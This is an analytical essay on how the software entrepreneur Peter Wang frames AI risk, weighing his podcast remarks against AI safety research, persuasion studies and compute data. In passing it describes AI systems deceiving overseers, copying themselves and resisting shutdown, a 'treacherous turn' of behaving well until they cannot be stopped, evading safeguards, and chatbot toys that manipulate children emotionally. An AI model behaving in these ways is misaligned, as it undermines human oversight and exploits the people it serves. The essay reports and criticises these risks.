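# Peter Wang on how AI risk is framed in public debate

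## Who Peter Wang is and where he has spoken about AI risk

Peter Wang is a software developer and entrepreneur who co-founded Anaconda, a company in Austin, Texas, that makes tools for Python, a programming language on which much data science and machine learning depends. He is now its Chief AI and Innovation Officer. In podcast conversations between 2021 and 2026, he has argued that public debate focuses on the wrong dangers of artificial intelligence. He expects a gradual loss of people's autonomy to systems that a few others control, rather than the robot takeover or new atomic bomb that people picture.

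Wang objects to the debate about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control of its future. He has made his case almost entirely in speech, and much of it is available in writing only as machine transcripts and show notes, so some views attributed to him are better supported than others.

### From physics to Anaconda

Wang earned a bachelor's degree in physics from Cornell University, then worked in software for fifteen years in fields including 3D graphics, geophysics, financial risk modelling and medical imaging, according to Anaconda's official biography, *Peter Wang*. He started using Python in the late 1990s, in his first job after college, while writing computer graphics in C++, a more laborious language. He took about two computer science courses as a student, he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Peter Wang*.

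That makes him fairly typical of the people who built scientific Python. As Wang told Fridman, its core libraries came from researchers and graduate students who needed a tool for their own field and had little time to make one. They kept each project small and relied on what colleagues had already written. NumPy, which does fast arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, began this way, as did several of the packages now built on it. Wang helped create PyData, the community and conference series for users and makers of these packages.

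In 2012 he founded Anaconda with Hugo Shi and Travis Oliphant, who was central to creating NumPy, according to the financial data site Zonebourse. Oliphant ran the company and Wang was chief technology officer, a job he liked. In *What Comes After Code*, a High Signal podcast episode aimed at data science leaders, Wang recalled that he became chief executive as a stopgap and stayed for years, though he did not much like the personnel and investor work. By early 2025 he had spent roughly a year in the AI post, which he described as exploring which claims about AI are real and what Anaconda and the wider open-source world should do about them. He also leads the company's AI Incubator, which works on data privacy, decentralised computing and edge computing, which runs programs on local devices instead of in a distant data centre.

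Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and reuse. Anaconda, Wang's employer, gathers such code into bundles whose parts work together and sells products built on it, so it has a commercial stake in AI that customers can run for themselves. Wang told High Signal that Anaconda had also put about $30 million into open-source projects over the years. The figure is his own, given in conversation, and he called it a drop in the bucket compared with the unpaid work of everyone else. Anaconda helped to start JupyterLab and maintains Jupyter Notebook, a program in which data scientists keep code, results and notes on one page.

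The unpaid work strongly influences how he sees AI. Models that write code learned to do so from programs and answers that volunteers had posted online over decades. Wang complained that the public credit goes to the founders who add the last layer and then appear beside politicians, while the people who maintain the layers underneath stay invisible. He said he was not bitter about this but wanted to name it. That history probably helps explain why he advocates open AI. He also knows how shared software spreads, who pays for it, how large companies adopt new tools and where they get stuck. His career gives him less authority on whether a future system could escape human control, because he has worked on the tools beneath machine learning, not in the few large laboratories that train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

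The Center for Humane Technology's *Team and Board* page lists Wang as a board member alongside co-founder Tristan Harris. The Center became known for criticising apps designed to capture attention, and several of the harms Wang fears from AI closely resemble those it has campaigned against in social media.

### The debate in autumn 2026

Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, sorted fears about existential risk into three groups. Somebody might use a powerful model to design a biological weapon or cripple critical infrastructure. A system with enough autonomy might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. Or AI might improve AI faster than people can understand or contain.

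The second and third fears combine into the argument that alarms many researchers most. In this argument, a laboratory builds a system good enough to do AI research. That system helps to build a better one, and so on, until machines far outperform people at nearly everything, which researchers call superintelligence. If the final system has learned goals its makers didn't intend, it would have reasons to hide this and the means to do so, and nobody could correct the mistake. Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making a system's goals match the intended ones. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he said that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it for good, in which case most people could die.

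Researchers often summarize all this as "p(doom)", their personal probability of catastrophe. Axios collected several of these estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has said 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures measure different things. Amodei's covers a broader and vaguer class of outcomes than Hubinger's, which is limited to extinction and has a deadline. None of them is an observed frequency, and Axios noted that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for not knowing. People outside take it as literally as they would an airline's announcement of a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

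The two camps are informally known as "doomers," who expect catastrophe, and "boomers," who want to speed AI up. Wang uses both words disparagingly.

For years this argument stayed mostly among specialists. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post on X accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger publicly backed him and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the post's views with those of earlier posts about leaving AI laboratories. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which made a very similar complaint, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million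 in its first two days.

Politicians responded within days, including Americans on both the right and the left. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent who was already proposing a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for fellow senators. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

Lichtenberg mostly credits timing for this post spreading more widely than Leike's. Opposition to data centres had hardened during 2026 over electricity prices and local disruption, and by September at least 71% of Americans in two polls opposed having one built nearby. People who already resented the industry were ready to believe the worst of it. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing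 it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the 110 million views are good evidence of how prominent the extinction framing had become, but not of how likely extinction is.

### The record of what Wang has said

Most of Wang's remarks on the subject predate Coxon's post, some by years. Peter Wang is a common name, but the sources can be linked to the same man. On his long-running interview podcast, the former technology executive Jim Rutt introduced his guest as Anaconda's chief executive and as the Peter Wang whom Fridman had interviewed (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 092*).

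The Fridman interview, episode 250 of that podcast, dates from December 2021, eleven months before the release of ChatGPT, so it shows which of Wang's concerns came before the AI boom. It runs to well over two and a half hours, mostly about Python, philosophy and what Wang calls the meaning crisis, with a chapter of about thirteen minutes on AI. He was already saying that people should talk less about machine learning and more about cybernetic systems, which repeatedly sense their surroundings, act, check the result and adjust. He used "cybernetic" only for software that runs this loop without a person in it, and he thought the ethical and governance questions raised by such software were the most important in the field. The circulating transcript was machine-generated by a third party and misspells even the host's surname, so it is adequate for following his argument, but the recording is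 the authority for exact wording.

An undated appearance on the 26.1 AI Podcast, from Wang's years as chief executive, is harder to use as evidence. According to the hosts' summary, he compared AI with the early atomic age, when the public was keen on all things nuclear. In the summary's account of the comparison, people could at least easily picture the damage a nuclear accident could do, whereas people with a smart speaker on the table have little idea of the computing power behind it. Wang later attacked politicians for likening AI to the bomb, but the few lines of show notes are not enough to establish how far he meant his own comparison. He seems to have been making a point about public ignorance more than about explosive power.

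He returned to Rutt's programme for episode 278, which came out on 2 January 2025. The two men probably recorded it about two weeks earlier, because Rutt describes a scientific paper from 17 December as a couple of days old. They are friends who talk most weeks. Most of The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 278* concerns copyright and the merits of small models. Early on, Wang spends a few minutes on information systems that outpace the people using them, and connects these to the fears of those who expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as a person) to destroy humanity. Rutt does not pursue this point and goes straight on to a paper about how slowly people think.

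The High Signal episode followed in February 2025. Its host, Hugo Bowne-Anderson, gives the date on air as Thursday 10 February, but the 10th was a Monday. Wang says he was at the AI summit in Paris the week before, which took place on 10 and 11 February, so the most likely date is Thursday the 20th. This conversation is the most useful one for understanding his objections to the dominant framings. He had just watched politicians compare AI to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and he was irritated. His irritation is part of the evidence, but it is also a reason for some care, because he was speaking off the cuff to a sympathetic host in an episode mainly about how engineers should adapt to AI.

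The transcripts of episode 278 and of High Signal both carry a notice that neither the show nor Wang has revised them and that readers should check before quoting. The High Signal transcript garbles Wang's first name in its opening minutes. Both transcripts are a good guide to his arguments but a poor one to his exact wording.

Wang had another long conversation with Rutt, *EP 343 Worldviews*, in the spring of 2026, judging by his mention of spring planting and the 17 February date of The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 332 Worldviews* (2026). Rutt asked him about metaphysics, religion, game theory and the sacred, so AI comes up only occasionally, mainly in a complaint about how crude the argument between the camps has become and in some closing remarks. The episode is still the best source for the social thinking behind his view of AI, especially collective sensemaking, his term for how groups of people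 work out together what is true and what to do about it. The transcript carries a warning about minor errors only, but it attributes at least two of Rutt's questions to Wang, which matters little once a reader has noticed.

The last is "Beyond Skynet", an episode from the summer of 2026 named after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Plutopia News Network's *Peter Wang* page is undated, but it says he draws on a Vatican summit about AI and nuclear weapons. This matches an event that Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) places on the Vatican's grounds at Castel Gandolfo on 14 to 16 July. If that was the summit, the conversation took place after mid-July.

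The Plutopia page has the neatest summary of Wang's position, which is that AI's worst dangers will look less like a violent takeover than like an unobtrusive erosion of human autonomy. That summary is the hosts' paraphrase, as is nearly everything else on the page, including the long list of harms and the proposed remedies. The page quotes Wang in only one passage, where he says that he does not worry much about Skynet and imagines an AI takeover by cute toys that spy on families and nudge their decisions. The passage supports the summary's emphasis on unobtrusive dangers over violent ones. It does not show how he would rank, for example, surveillance against unequal access, or what he meant by the "constitutional approach to intelligence" that the hosts say he called for.

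## Why he rejects the Skynet and atomic bomb comparisons

### Eighty lines of Python

While politicians at the Paris summit in February 2025 talked of a new Manhattan Project, Wang held up his phone to show about 80 lines of Python, the core of the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other large language models. "It's not the bomb," he told High Signal a week later. He said a country that wants its own model doesn't need an enrichment plant, only that code, a lot of text and a supercomputer perhaps slightly bigger than a university's.

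The talk of a race annoyed Wang as much as the imagery did. It reminded him of Tom Lehrer's song "Who's Next?", in which one country after another gets the bomb. He also doubted that a frontier model has to cost a hundred billion dollars. He agreed that AI has dangers, but argued that people who hear that some country is building Skynet will get scared and boycott the technology, without ever discussing what it does or how to use it.

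Wang thought his screenshot came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who likes to write very short teaching versions of AI programs. A year later Karpathy published one, *microgpt*, that illustrates the argument better. It fits a small language model and the code that trains it into 200 lines of plain Python.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. For each token the program looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, and multiplies it by tables of learned numbers to get three more vectors, the query, the key and the value. It then compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of every token so far. The score for each is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results), divided by the square root of *d*, the number of entries:

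score = (*q* · *k*) / √*d*

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the program multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. In Karpathy's example, the tokens are single letters, and the model has reached the second "m" of "emma". The query there might match recent vowels, which would give the earlier "e" a high weight and add information about it to the prediction.

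A few more multiplications give a score for every possible next token. During training, the program checks the probability it gave to the token that came next, adjusts each learned number slightly to raise that probability, and repeats. Karpathy's model takes 1,000 of these steps, each using one first name, and then produces plausible new names such as "karia" and "kamon".

Karpathy writes that "everything else is just efficiency," and he is right about the algorithm. But what a model learns is stored in its parameters, the numbers set during training. Karpathy's toy model has 4,192 parameters, while a large commercial model has hundreds of billions, and setting them takes trillions of tokens and thousands of chips running for months, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026).

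The costs differ just as widely. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a fuller Karpathy project, a ChatGPT-style system in about 8,000 lines of code. Training a model that can just about hold a conversation takes four hours on eight rented H100 chips, or 32 chip-hours, and costs roughly $100 at about $24 an hour for all eight. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on the same kind of chip for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from July 2024, about a million times as many. At the rental price in Willison's example, that run alone would cost more than $90 million. Laboratories seldom publish such figures for their newest models, so this comparison relies on a model more than two years old and probably understates the current gap.

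The instructions for the bomb were fairly short too. Physicists trusted the design of the uranium weapon enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test, and the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on producing uranium and plutonium. (Wang cites the Hanford site as an enrichment plant, but it made plutonium.) Wang is therefore comparing the instructions for AI with the materials for the bomb. The scarce material for AI would be advanced chips. A handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, make the best ones, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022.

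Wang is right that AI differs from the atomic bomb, but one difference makes AI harder to contain. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas a trained model is a file. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it in hours and run it on far less hardware than was needed to train it.

His argument also doesn't address one common use of the comparison. In 2023, many leading researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That comparison is about how much is at stake, which doesn't depend on the length of the code. Shapira, who hosts debates about AI catastrophe, still asks guests whether they would sign the statement.

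Wang does take the literal link between AI and nuclear weapons seriously. According to the Plutopia hosts' summary, he warns against using poorly understood, probabilistic systems in military decisions. A 2026 declaration described by the journalist Elizabeth Djinis similarly says that no automatic system should ever make the final decision to use a nuclear weapon.

### Whether cheap copies make the race pointless

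Wang cited DeepSeek as evidence that a hundred billion dollars is unnecessary. The Chinese company's cheap and capable models had startled the industry a few weeks before, and he said it had distilled their abilities from GPT-4. Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, so even if he is right, someone had already paid to build the stronger model. DeepSeek's own figure of about $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model also leaves out earlier research and failed experiments.

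Wang therefore has a good argument for a country that is willing to follow the leaders, since it can avoid most of the spending that being first requires.

Wang had partly made this point himself. In *Peter Wang on AI, Copyright, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, he suggested that giant models may turn out to be useful mainly for improving small ones. Rutt had just tried Qwen, a 32-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. It matched GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on three of Rutt's coding projects, but made up books and speeches when asked who he was.

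Wang based two forecasts on this sort of experience. He told High Signal that models would keep shrinking, with a further hundredfold gain in performance, and that the big ones would converge until they were basically the same model. The second forecast draws on the "Platonic representation hypothesis", a 2024 proposal that models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable and general. A model that recognises only cats has little in common with one that recognises only aeroplanes, but two models trained on most of what people have written arrange concepts in similar ways because that writing describes the same world.

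The first forecast holds for particular jobs, as Rutt's coding test suggests. Wang said that models cut down from hundreds of billions of parameters to a few billion keep 85% to 90% of their performance. But the big models had not shrunk a year later. In 2026 Karpathy still put modern language models at hundreds of billions of parameters, compared with 1.6 billion for GPT-2 in 2019. The second forecast, even if it is right, is not enough to support Wang's argument, because two models may encode the concept of a dog in much the same way and still differ greatly in the work they can do. As long as models differ in this way, governments and companies have a reason to pay to have the best ones.

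### A takeover by cute toys

In the 2026 Plutopia conversation, Wang says he does not worry much about Skynet because anyone trying to take over humanity with AI would avoid anything that looks like the films. He argues this by red teaming, which means planning an attack to find the gaps in a defence. A metal robot that shoots people is an obvious enemy, and people would set out to destroy it. An attacker would instead send Furbies, the furry talking toys of the late 1990s. Children would love them, and the toys would listen in and nudge the family's decisions.

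The reasoning is good, but it doesn't support that conclusion. If a competent takeover would look harmless, we can infer very little from the absence of menacing robots. Anyone who accepts the argument ought to worry more, because they can no longer rely on that warning sign. Wang has shown that the films are a poor guide to what a takeover would look like, but not how likely one is.

People who study deceptive AI reached the same view long ago. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a system with aims of its own behaves well while it is weak, because its makers could still shut it down, and acts on those aims only once they no longer can. Safe and dangerous systems would therefore both behave well during testing.

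Wang also leaves unclear who is behind the toys. His phrase about taking over humanity "with AI" suggests a person or company using a tool, which would make this a case of surveillance and persuasion by the powerful. A few words later he speaks of the robots that take us out, as if the machines were the attackers. Limits on what a toy's maker may record would help against a company, but would do little against a system that hides its aims from its maker as well.

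Wang had this idea before he applied it to Furbies. In 2021 he told Fridman that systems that feel like overbearing control would lose out to systems that give their members a feeling of agency and happy coincidence. He was imagining millions of AI agents joined in a hive mind, which for a robot in the swarm would be like talking to God. He made this sound rather attractive, but Fridman was uneasy. Wang's scenario of a takeover by toys relies on much the same mechanism, but in it the people being steered are victims.

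In the same interview, he said visible disasters worried him less because everyone can see that a nuclear explosion is bad, while the damage from social media builds up unnoticed. This is a fair point about slow harms, but it is less reassuring about fast ones, because seeing a disaster helps only if there is still time to respond.

An AI takeover need not involve a plot or a hostile machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it, and a firm or country that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. The result could be a permanent loss of human influence.

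This is very close to Wang's own position. In an episode of The Jim Rutt Show (2026) dated 19 May, he blamed large social harms on "micro-abdications", the many small moments in which people let a feed or an app choose for them. According to Rutt's *Peter Wang on the Metaphysics of Quality, Sucker's Bets, and Ofness*, Wang also complained that the argument between "Doomer" and "Foomer" is depressingly facile. Some of it is, but Kulveit and his colleagues are AI safety researchers, and they class the quiet version as an existential risk. People inside the debate had already put forward what Wang presents as an alternative to it.

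### Control loops that outrun people

Wang prefers to start from cybernetics. In their January 2025 episode, he reminded Rutt that early computing grew partly out of gunnery machines that tracked aircraft or kept a battleship's guns on target while the ship rolled. He thinks people now see computers as screens to click on and have forgotten that computers also sensed and acted in a loop.

His best example is the fighter jet. Rutt brought up fly-by-wire, in which a computer sits between the pilot's stick and the aircraft's moving surfaces, and said that no human could keep an F-22 in the air unaided. Wang added the F-16, which was deliberately designed to be unstable decades earlier. The pilot uses the stick to indicate what the plane should do, and the computer tracks the plane's motion and constantly corrects it faster than a person could. Some jets keep flying when the pilot blacks out,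 which has saved lives. Wang calls the "wire" "a pleasant fiction" that lets pilots feel they are in charge.

He then turned to information systems and a world in which the loop is "running ahead of us, and it could run away from us". He conceded that this veers into the doomers' territory, which makes his disagreement with them one of emphasis and tone.

The jet example supports only the first half of his sentence. The jet's computer reacts faster than the pilot, but the pilot still chooses where to go, and engineers tested the control program before anyone flew with it. People can delegate a task without losing control of it. They lose control when the computer also starts to choose the destination, or when nobody can take over from it. Wang doesn't explain how a system gets from delegation to loss of control. The researchers he criticises have at least tried to, with their arguments about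 AI that improves AI and learns unintended goals.

Wang's other example is financial markets, which he told Fridman in 2021 are the biggest cybernetic system in the world and already a superintelligence. No individual controls them. A profession of analysts and television pundits exists to explain their behavior, and the people closest to them exploit that position to get rich. Wang expected the same to happen around AI. He also pointed to flash crashes, sudden price collapses that automated traders can cause and that no designer of the market intended.

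Fridman objected that a market is superintelligent only in the way a weather model is, because it solves one kind of problem very well. He meant systems that people deal with as individuals, with personalities and something to lose. Markets also fit poorly with Wang's own definition, which leaves humans out of the loop, because humans decide what to buy, write the trading programs and can shut an exchange. After the crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour, regulators made exchanges pause trading in any large company's share that moved too far too fast. Markets show that a system can harm people without malice or a mind. But regulators could add this safeguard after the crash because the market couldn't conceal its activity or copy itself elsewhere.

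Wang told High Signal that he thought the software around AI agents would develop along the same lines as factory safety measures. He said factories don't ban industrial robot arms, which can kill anyone within reach, but put up cages, paint lines on the floor and fit a red button. The host presumed that factories had adopted these measures only after serious failures. Wang replied that one would hope people had more foresight, but that they probably hadn't.

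People can learn from accidents only if they survive the first ones and can still add safeguards afterwards. A model that can plan its way around obstacles might look for gaps in its safeguards, which a robot arm in a cage doesn't do. Wang's low worry about Skynet therefore depends on people building safeguards in time, and his argument about toys doesn't show that they will.

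## The harms he puts first

Wang has never published a ranked list of AI's dangers. Plutopia's summary of the 2026 conversation lists about a dozen in no obvious order, including healthcare advice and the burden that data centres put on their neighbours. Four of them also appear in his earlier interviews. He fears that AI will steer people without their noticing, leave a few owners with too much power, and wreck what remains of shared knowledge. He also fears that institutions will trust it with decisions it isn't reliable enough to make.

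### The toy that listens

Wang imagines a Furby that spies on a family and nudges their decisions, and the spying should make the nudging work better. A microphone in the playroom picks up what the parents argue about and what they plan to buy. A language model can use this to make a suggestion, and whoever runs the toy can learn from the family's reaction which suggestions work. This is a control loop like the one in a fighter jet, but it corrects people's behaviour.

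In 2021 Wang told Fridman that social media was the first technology to run a loop of this kind around people's attention, and far from the last. He thought Western philosophy had prepared people badly for it, because it treats each person as a sovereign chooser. Although each user chooses to open the app, the company deals with everyone at once, and their choices add up to group behaviour that makes it a lot of money. He added that an app that breaks up a family harms more than the individuals in it.

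Fridman objected that people learn. He had once eaten too much sugar, noticed that it made him feel bad and changed his habits, and he expected users to want "sugar-free social media" too. Wang agreed that a self-aware adult can manage this, but thought a 15-year-old whose entire social life runs through an app mostly can't. He also thought that technology changes what people want, so someone used to fast cuts finds it harder to pay attention to anything slow.

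The teenager is a good example for social media but a weaker one for AI. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but they can quit a chatbot without losing anybody. A talking toy needs another way to keep a child engaged, and affection might work. In 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested toys with built-in chatbots and found that some acted dismayed when the tester wanted to leave, which crudely encourages more play. Some also talked about sex or explained where to find matches and knives. Wang imagines a toy that its owner controls skilfully, but these makers seem to have had too little control over their products.

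The best evidence on persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, the researchers measured how much a conversation with one of 19 language models changed the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. Extra training in persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51%, and a well-chosen instruction increased it by as much as 27%. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

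Giving a model details about the person it was talking to, the kind of information spying would provide, made it less than one percentage point more persuasive on average. The experiments therefore support Wang's fear of nudging, but not his assumption that it depends on surveillance. They don't settle the question, because each model had only a few facts about a stranger and one short conversation, while a toy could listen to the same family for years. The extra training also made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so this kind of influence is available to many more people than the owners of the largest laboratories.

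### Informational serfs

Plutopia's hosts say Wang wants to protect people from becoming "informational serfs", but they don't explain the phrase. A medieval serf had a plot to farm, but owed the lord labour and couldn't leave. The natural reading is that people will live and work on systems that somebody else owns, make those systems valuable by using them, and be able to take little of that value with them if they leave.

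Wang's account of Facebook fits this reading. He told Fridman that the old internet was connecting people just fine, and that Facebook then let anyone post pictures or text and amplified the posts. The network grew rapidly because users kept supplying material for one another. To make money from this, Facebook became "a gatekeeper on everybody's attention". Users attract the audience, and the company decides what that audience sees and charges advertisers to reach it. Wang returned to the subject in a 2026 conversation with Rutt, whose notes list "joint attention", a group's ability to attend to the same thing together, as a scarce resource that belongs to everyone and that social media has damaged.

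His other argument about power concerns physical resources. In 2021 he complained that consumer culture sells people status games over the latest phone or a limited-edition sneaker. Really wealthy people, he said, compete for factories, fuel and the rare earths that go into the next generation of robots. He warned anyone who competes only in the virtual games that the people with the hard resources "are going to own you".

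Fridman replied that money is itself virtual, and that a basketball star like LeBron James could in theory earn more than the owners of his team. Wang answered that money depends on law and taxes, and therefore on states whose command of land and resources nobody has challenged for a long time. He granted that a successful YouTuber can turn status into real dollars, but most people only spend money on status. He also complained that companies with absentee owners can amass more than anyone around them, then bully their workers and a political system designed to represent individuals.

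The political scientist Stanger (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*. She argues that a few private firms are writing the rules of a system through which citizens will read, remember and decide, and that people inside it have "no exit and no voice".

"No exit" overstates the position of someone who uses a chatbot today, because switching to a rival product is easy. Wang himself gave reasons to expect this to last. In *Open Source AI Governance* (What's Up with Tech?, summer 2025), he said that leading teams keep overtaking one another and that much of a model's value comes from public data. He therefore expected freely available models to be good enough to put heavy pressure on prices. If he is right, nobody will become a serf because they lack a decent model, but years of personal history stored with one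 company, or the cost of the machines that run the models, might still make it hard to leave.

Data on AI supercomputers support his point about hard resources. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Companies' share of the total computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% to about 80%, while the share held by governments and universities fell. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. The largest system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips and about $7 billion worth of hardware. The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the shares are rough, but the shift towards companies is too large to be a sampling accident.

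The word "serf" may even be too hopeful. Lords needed their serfs' labour, which gave the serfs some bargaining power, and a good deal more after the Black Death made workers scarce. Kulveit and his colleagues worry that the owners of AI may no longer need most people's work.

### Zombie institutions and Dunbar's number

Wang told Fridman that people now work out what is true in two bad ways. They defer to "massive aging zombie institutions", or they go online and try to do it alone. By "zombie" he presumably meant organisations that still have staff and authority but no longer do their job. He wanted people to form groups for collective sensemaking instead, each between half and five times Dunbar's number in size.

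Dunbar's number, about 150, is an estimate of how many people someone can keep up a stable relationship with. In the early 1990s the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar noticed that primates with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. He fitted a line to the data and got a group size of roughly 148 for humans. Wang's range therefore runs from about 75 to 750 people. A group of that size can include a doctor and an accountant, and its members can still remember who has been right before.

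Fridman thought people overuse Dunbar's number, and that better tools might let someone connect deeply with many more people. Wang partly agreed, saying that two people who read each other's essays and find that they think alike can keep up a trusting friendship by meeting a few times a year. But he thought trust takes time and presence, and he doubted that anything could raise the limit more than about tenfold. The limit itself is uncertain. When Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues redid the calculation in *"Dunbar's number" deconstructed* (2021), one of their methods gave a 95% confidence interval from 4 people to 520. Wang's range is best read as describing any group larger than a family and smaller than a bureaucracy.

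Wang's model for such groups is open-source software. He said the people who built the core of scientific Python could once have fit in a van, and he and Fridman guessed that their work now creates billions of dollars of value a day. This shows how much a small group can do, but code is unusually easy to check. If a function returns the wrong answer, someone's program breaks and they complain. A group of 300 friends who are wrong about a vaccine or a distant war may not find out for years, and their trust in one another will help the mistake spread. Such groups would also still need laboratories and reporters, which large institutions mostly supply. Wang allowed for some of this, saying that the public would still have to trust somebody to interpret AI systems too complex for most people to follow.

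The 2026 summary adds deepfakes, political propaganda and the collapse of trusted institutions. Deepfakes are synthetic images, voices or videos of real people. They deceive people, and once everyone knows they are easy to make, a politician caught on a real recording can claim it is fake.

When Wang discussed deepfakes at length, on The Jim Rutt Show in January 2025, he mostly treated them as a question of who owns a person's likeness. He pointed out that legal protection for likeness varied between American states, and asked whether a company that hires an actor to voice one advertisement may train a model on the recording. If so, each job an actor takes could reduce their chance of getting another. Congress has since addressed part of the problem with the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.

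Since 2021 chatbots have given people another way to find things out. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources, and major errors of fact in 20%. These were consumer versions from mid-2025, and newer models may do better. But the broadcasters could run the test only because they still employed people who knew the right answers. If readers stop visiting the news sites that assistants draw on, fewer such people will have jobs, and the assistants will have less news to draw on.

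### Loans and launch orders

Near the end of the January 2025 episode, Wang imagined a lender that uses a language model to read loan applications. Most are typed, but a few are handwritten, and the applicants' grammar varies. The model might start to treat African-American English differently from what he called Harvard English, without anyone intending it. Years later, a regulator asks why the lender turned somebody down.

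To answer, the lender must be able to reconstruct which model it used, how it used it and which factors counted in the decision. Five years on, Wang said, better tools might let it examine the old model for bias and show whether the lender had done anything wrong. A lender that rents its model over the internet may be unable to do this, because the supplier keeps changing the model or its hidden instructions. Wang and Rutt agreed that these changes happen practically every day. Five years is also how long a rejected applicant in the United States generally has to sue under the main law against discrimination in lending.

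Reconstruction is harder than keeping a copy of the letter. A language model usually picks each token partly at random from the more likely ones, so the same application can get different answers. The lender would have to store the model's parameters, instructions and settings, along with the application. It could then run the case many times, rewrite the application in another dialect with the same facts, and see whether the answers changed.

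Valentin Hofmann and colleagues used a test of this sort in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (2024). They showed language models text in African-American English and in standard American English, and the models matched speakers of African-American English with less prestigious jobs. Wang's worry about grammar was therefore realistic. He didn't mention that a lender that archived its model properly might be easier to hold to account than one that never used AI, because a model can be rerun and a human loan officer can't.

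Wang had explained the underlying problem to Fridman in 2021. Programmers traditionally tested a function on sample inputs and put it into use if it gave the right outputs. With machine learning, whether the system is correct depends on the particular inputs it receives, and for some inputs it will be unclear what the system should do. In the summer of 2025, soon after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced antisemitic posts, he imagined a medical support bot doing the same because a patient's name was Feinberg. He told What's Up with Tech? that drones, cars and household robots built on such systems must not be opaque, and that "there has to be a liability chain", so that somebody is accountable for the harm they cause.

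His oldest example is the armed drone. In 2021 he told Fridman that he had read about the Libyan army sending explosive drones into a marked area to find and destroy vehicles with no human in the loop. He was probably thinking of a report by United Nations experts on the 2020 fighting in Libya. It said that forces allied to the government had used weapons that could attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that any of them had picked a target on its own.

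By 2026 he was warning about military decisions generally. The Vatican summit mentioned in Plutopia's summary was almost certainly the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. It brought together more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear weapons researchers, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). After two days at Castel Gandolfo, the participants moved to Rome's Capitoline Hill, where they signed the Rome Declaration on 16 July (CADE, *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI*, 2026).

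There is no public evidence that Wang spoke at the assembly or signed the declaration. Neither Clarke nor Pugwash, one of the organising partners, mentions him. ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026) names five speakers for a panel on the morals of AI and war, and he is not one of them. The published declaration does not list its signatories. Wang may have been in the audience or only followed the event, so his warning about military AI should count as his own view, not the assembly's.

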